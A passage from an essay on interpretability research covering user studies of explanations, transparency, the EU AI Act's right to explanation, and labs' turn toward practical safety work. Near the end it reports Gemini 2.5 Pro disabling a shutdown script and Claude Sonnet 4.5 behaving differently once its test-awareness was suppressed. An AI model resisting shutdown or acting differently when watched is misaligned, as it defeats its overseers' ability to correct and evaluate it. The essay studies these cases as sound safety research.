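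Even when explanations really improve people's decisions, their content may not be the cause. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive text. Similar examples and LIME heatmaps both improved their decisions, but so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random. User studies therefore need a random control, just as ablation tests do.

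Language models are also poor substitutes for human readers. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested explanations meant to help people tell human writing from AI writing. With the initial explanations, a language model simulating a participant was right 76.4% of the time, while people did little better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the model could recognise AI text without help. When they trained the explanations on people's decisions, human accuracy reached 63.8%. None of the five other kinds of explanation raised accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%. Most automatic scores for neuron descriptions and attribution graphs also use language models as readers, so they may be a poor measure of how much a person would understand.

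Most of these experiments used heatmaps, examples or written arguments, so it remains unclear whether explanations based on hidden units would work better. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to testing this, using models that first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the answer. The intermediate steps therefore have labels from the start. Seeing the concepts seemed to help people work with the model, but letting people correct the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy and could lead people to trust the model too much.

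*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, proposes more direct tests, in which researchers show people an explanation and ask them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, identify the cause of an error or suggest a fix. The review warns that an explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to an expert in the subject, and vice versa. For example, a graph of 23 neurons could help a developer repair a medical model but be useless to a doctor deciding whether to believe its diagnosis.

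### One run and the rule behind it

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things that a person might know about a program:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm that the program follows as a whole.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what the program actually did on one occasion, including the data and hardware involved.

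Explaining a prediction from its activations is a way to gain run transparency, but the explanation may not hold for other inputs. In the small network with three hidden units, raising x2 lowers the output on (2, 1, 3) and raises it on (1, 2, 3). Someone who generalized from the first run would therefore expect raising x2 to lower the output in the second, which is wrong.

If a bank refuses someone a loan, an explanation of that decision might show that high debt lowered their score. It wouldn't show whether the bank treats everyone with that debt the same way, which they would need to know to complain of discrimination. Knowing the bank's general rule, even correctly, wouldn't show that someone mistyped the applicant's income or that a computer failed during the calculation.

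Explaining many cases can bring researchers closer to the rule, as the groups of circuits in GPT-2 small show, but the rule researchers infer is only as broad as the cases they chose.

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, argues for using models that people can understand directly. It points out that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every respect, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.

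One of her examples is predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. The formula behind COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used, is secret. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. The first rule predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20. A 19-year-old man can see exactly why the list predicts his arrest and that it predicts the same for every man his age, and he can argue that the rule is unfair.

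Rudin's case is strongest for data like these, with a small number of meaningful variables. It is weaker for tasks like conversation, which no known list of rules can handle. Her objection about faithfulness also applies mainly to methods that fit a second model to the first, as LIME does. Activations come from the network itself, so the objection doesn't apply to them until someone simplifies them. A graph small enough for a person to read omits most of the active units, and the reader has to trust that those units didn't matter. OpenAI has trained models with mostly zero weights to try to make the network itself more readable.

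Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of a single decision that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for assessing credit or choosing job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, on which the scope of Article 86 depends.

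The article does not require an organisation to disclose activations or weights. A bank could probably comply by stating which facts about the applicant mattered and how much its staff relied on the score. This would be more useful to most applicants than an attribution graph, but neither would show how the bank treats other applicants.

### What researchers now aim for

Some researchers once hoped to overcome these limits by explaining networks completely. Researchers at two of the leading laboratories are now less hopeful about this, and the reasons for studying networks from the inside have become more practical.

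Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who later criticised Cammarata's essay, made that case in August 2025 in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He argues against the view that neural networks are too complex to understand. Networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, he writes, so they should be easier to study than living things, and biologists have not given up. He also rejects the claim that interpretability research leads nowhere, arguing that it has already improved models. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

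Potts found safety the hardest objection to answer. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no one traced a circuit. Potts concluded that he still had no success story in safety. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for the long term. Anthropic's use of NLAs to find faulty training data comes closer to a success story, though Anthropic did not report whether removing the data solved the problem.

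In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from a problem that matters for safety, then choosing a measurable proxy task to show whether a method is making progress on it. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and they think they learned too little because they mostly measured reconstruction error and sparsity. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but these mostly did not. SAEs were still useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for.

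The team also advises trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

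In another case, activations were essential. Anthropic had found no misaligned behaviour when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers steered its activations to suppress that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Nanda and colleagues use this as their main example of the kind of work they want more of, and it required only a partial understanding of the model.

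One reader objected that this approach could steer people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen where their work would lead. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and they do not rule out more ambitious projects succeeding with time. But they expect that too many people will choose such work because they enjoy it. They suggest setting a time limit, then checking whether the findings help with a real task.

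Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey mentions monitoring models for misaligned thinking that doesn't appear in their output text, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, as in the incident investigations.

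One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The method that explained Gemini's behaviour depended on written reasoning that described what confused the model. If newer models write this down less often, investigators will have to learn more from the activations, even without a full account of the network.
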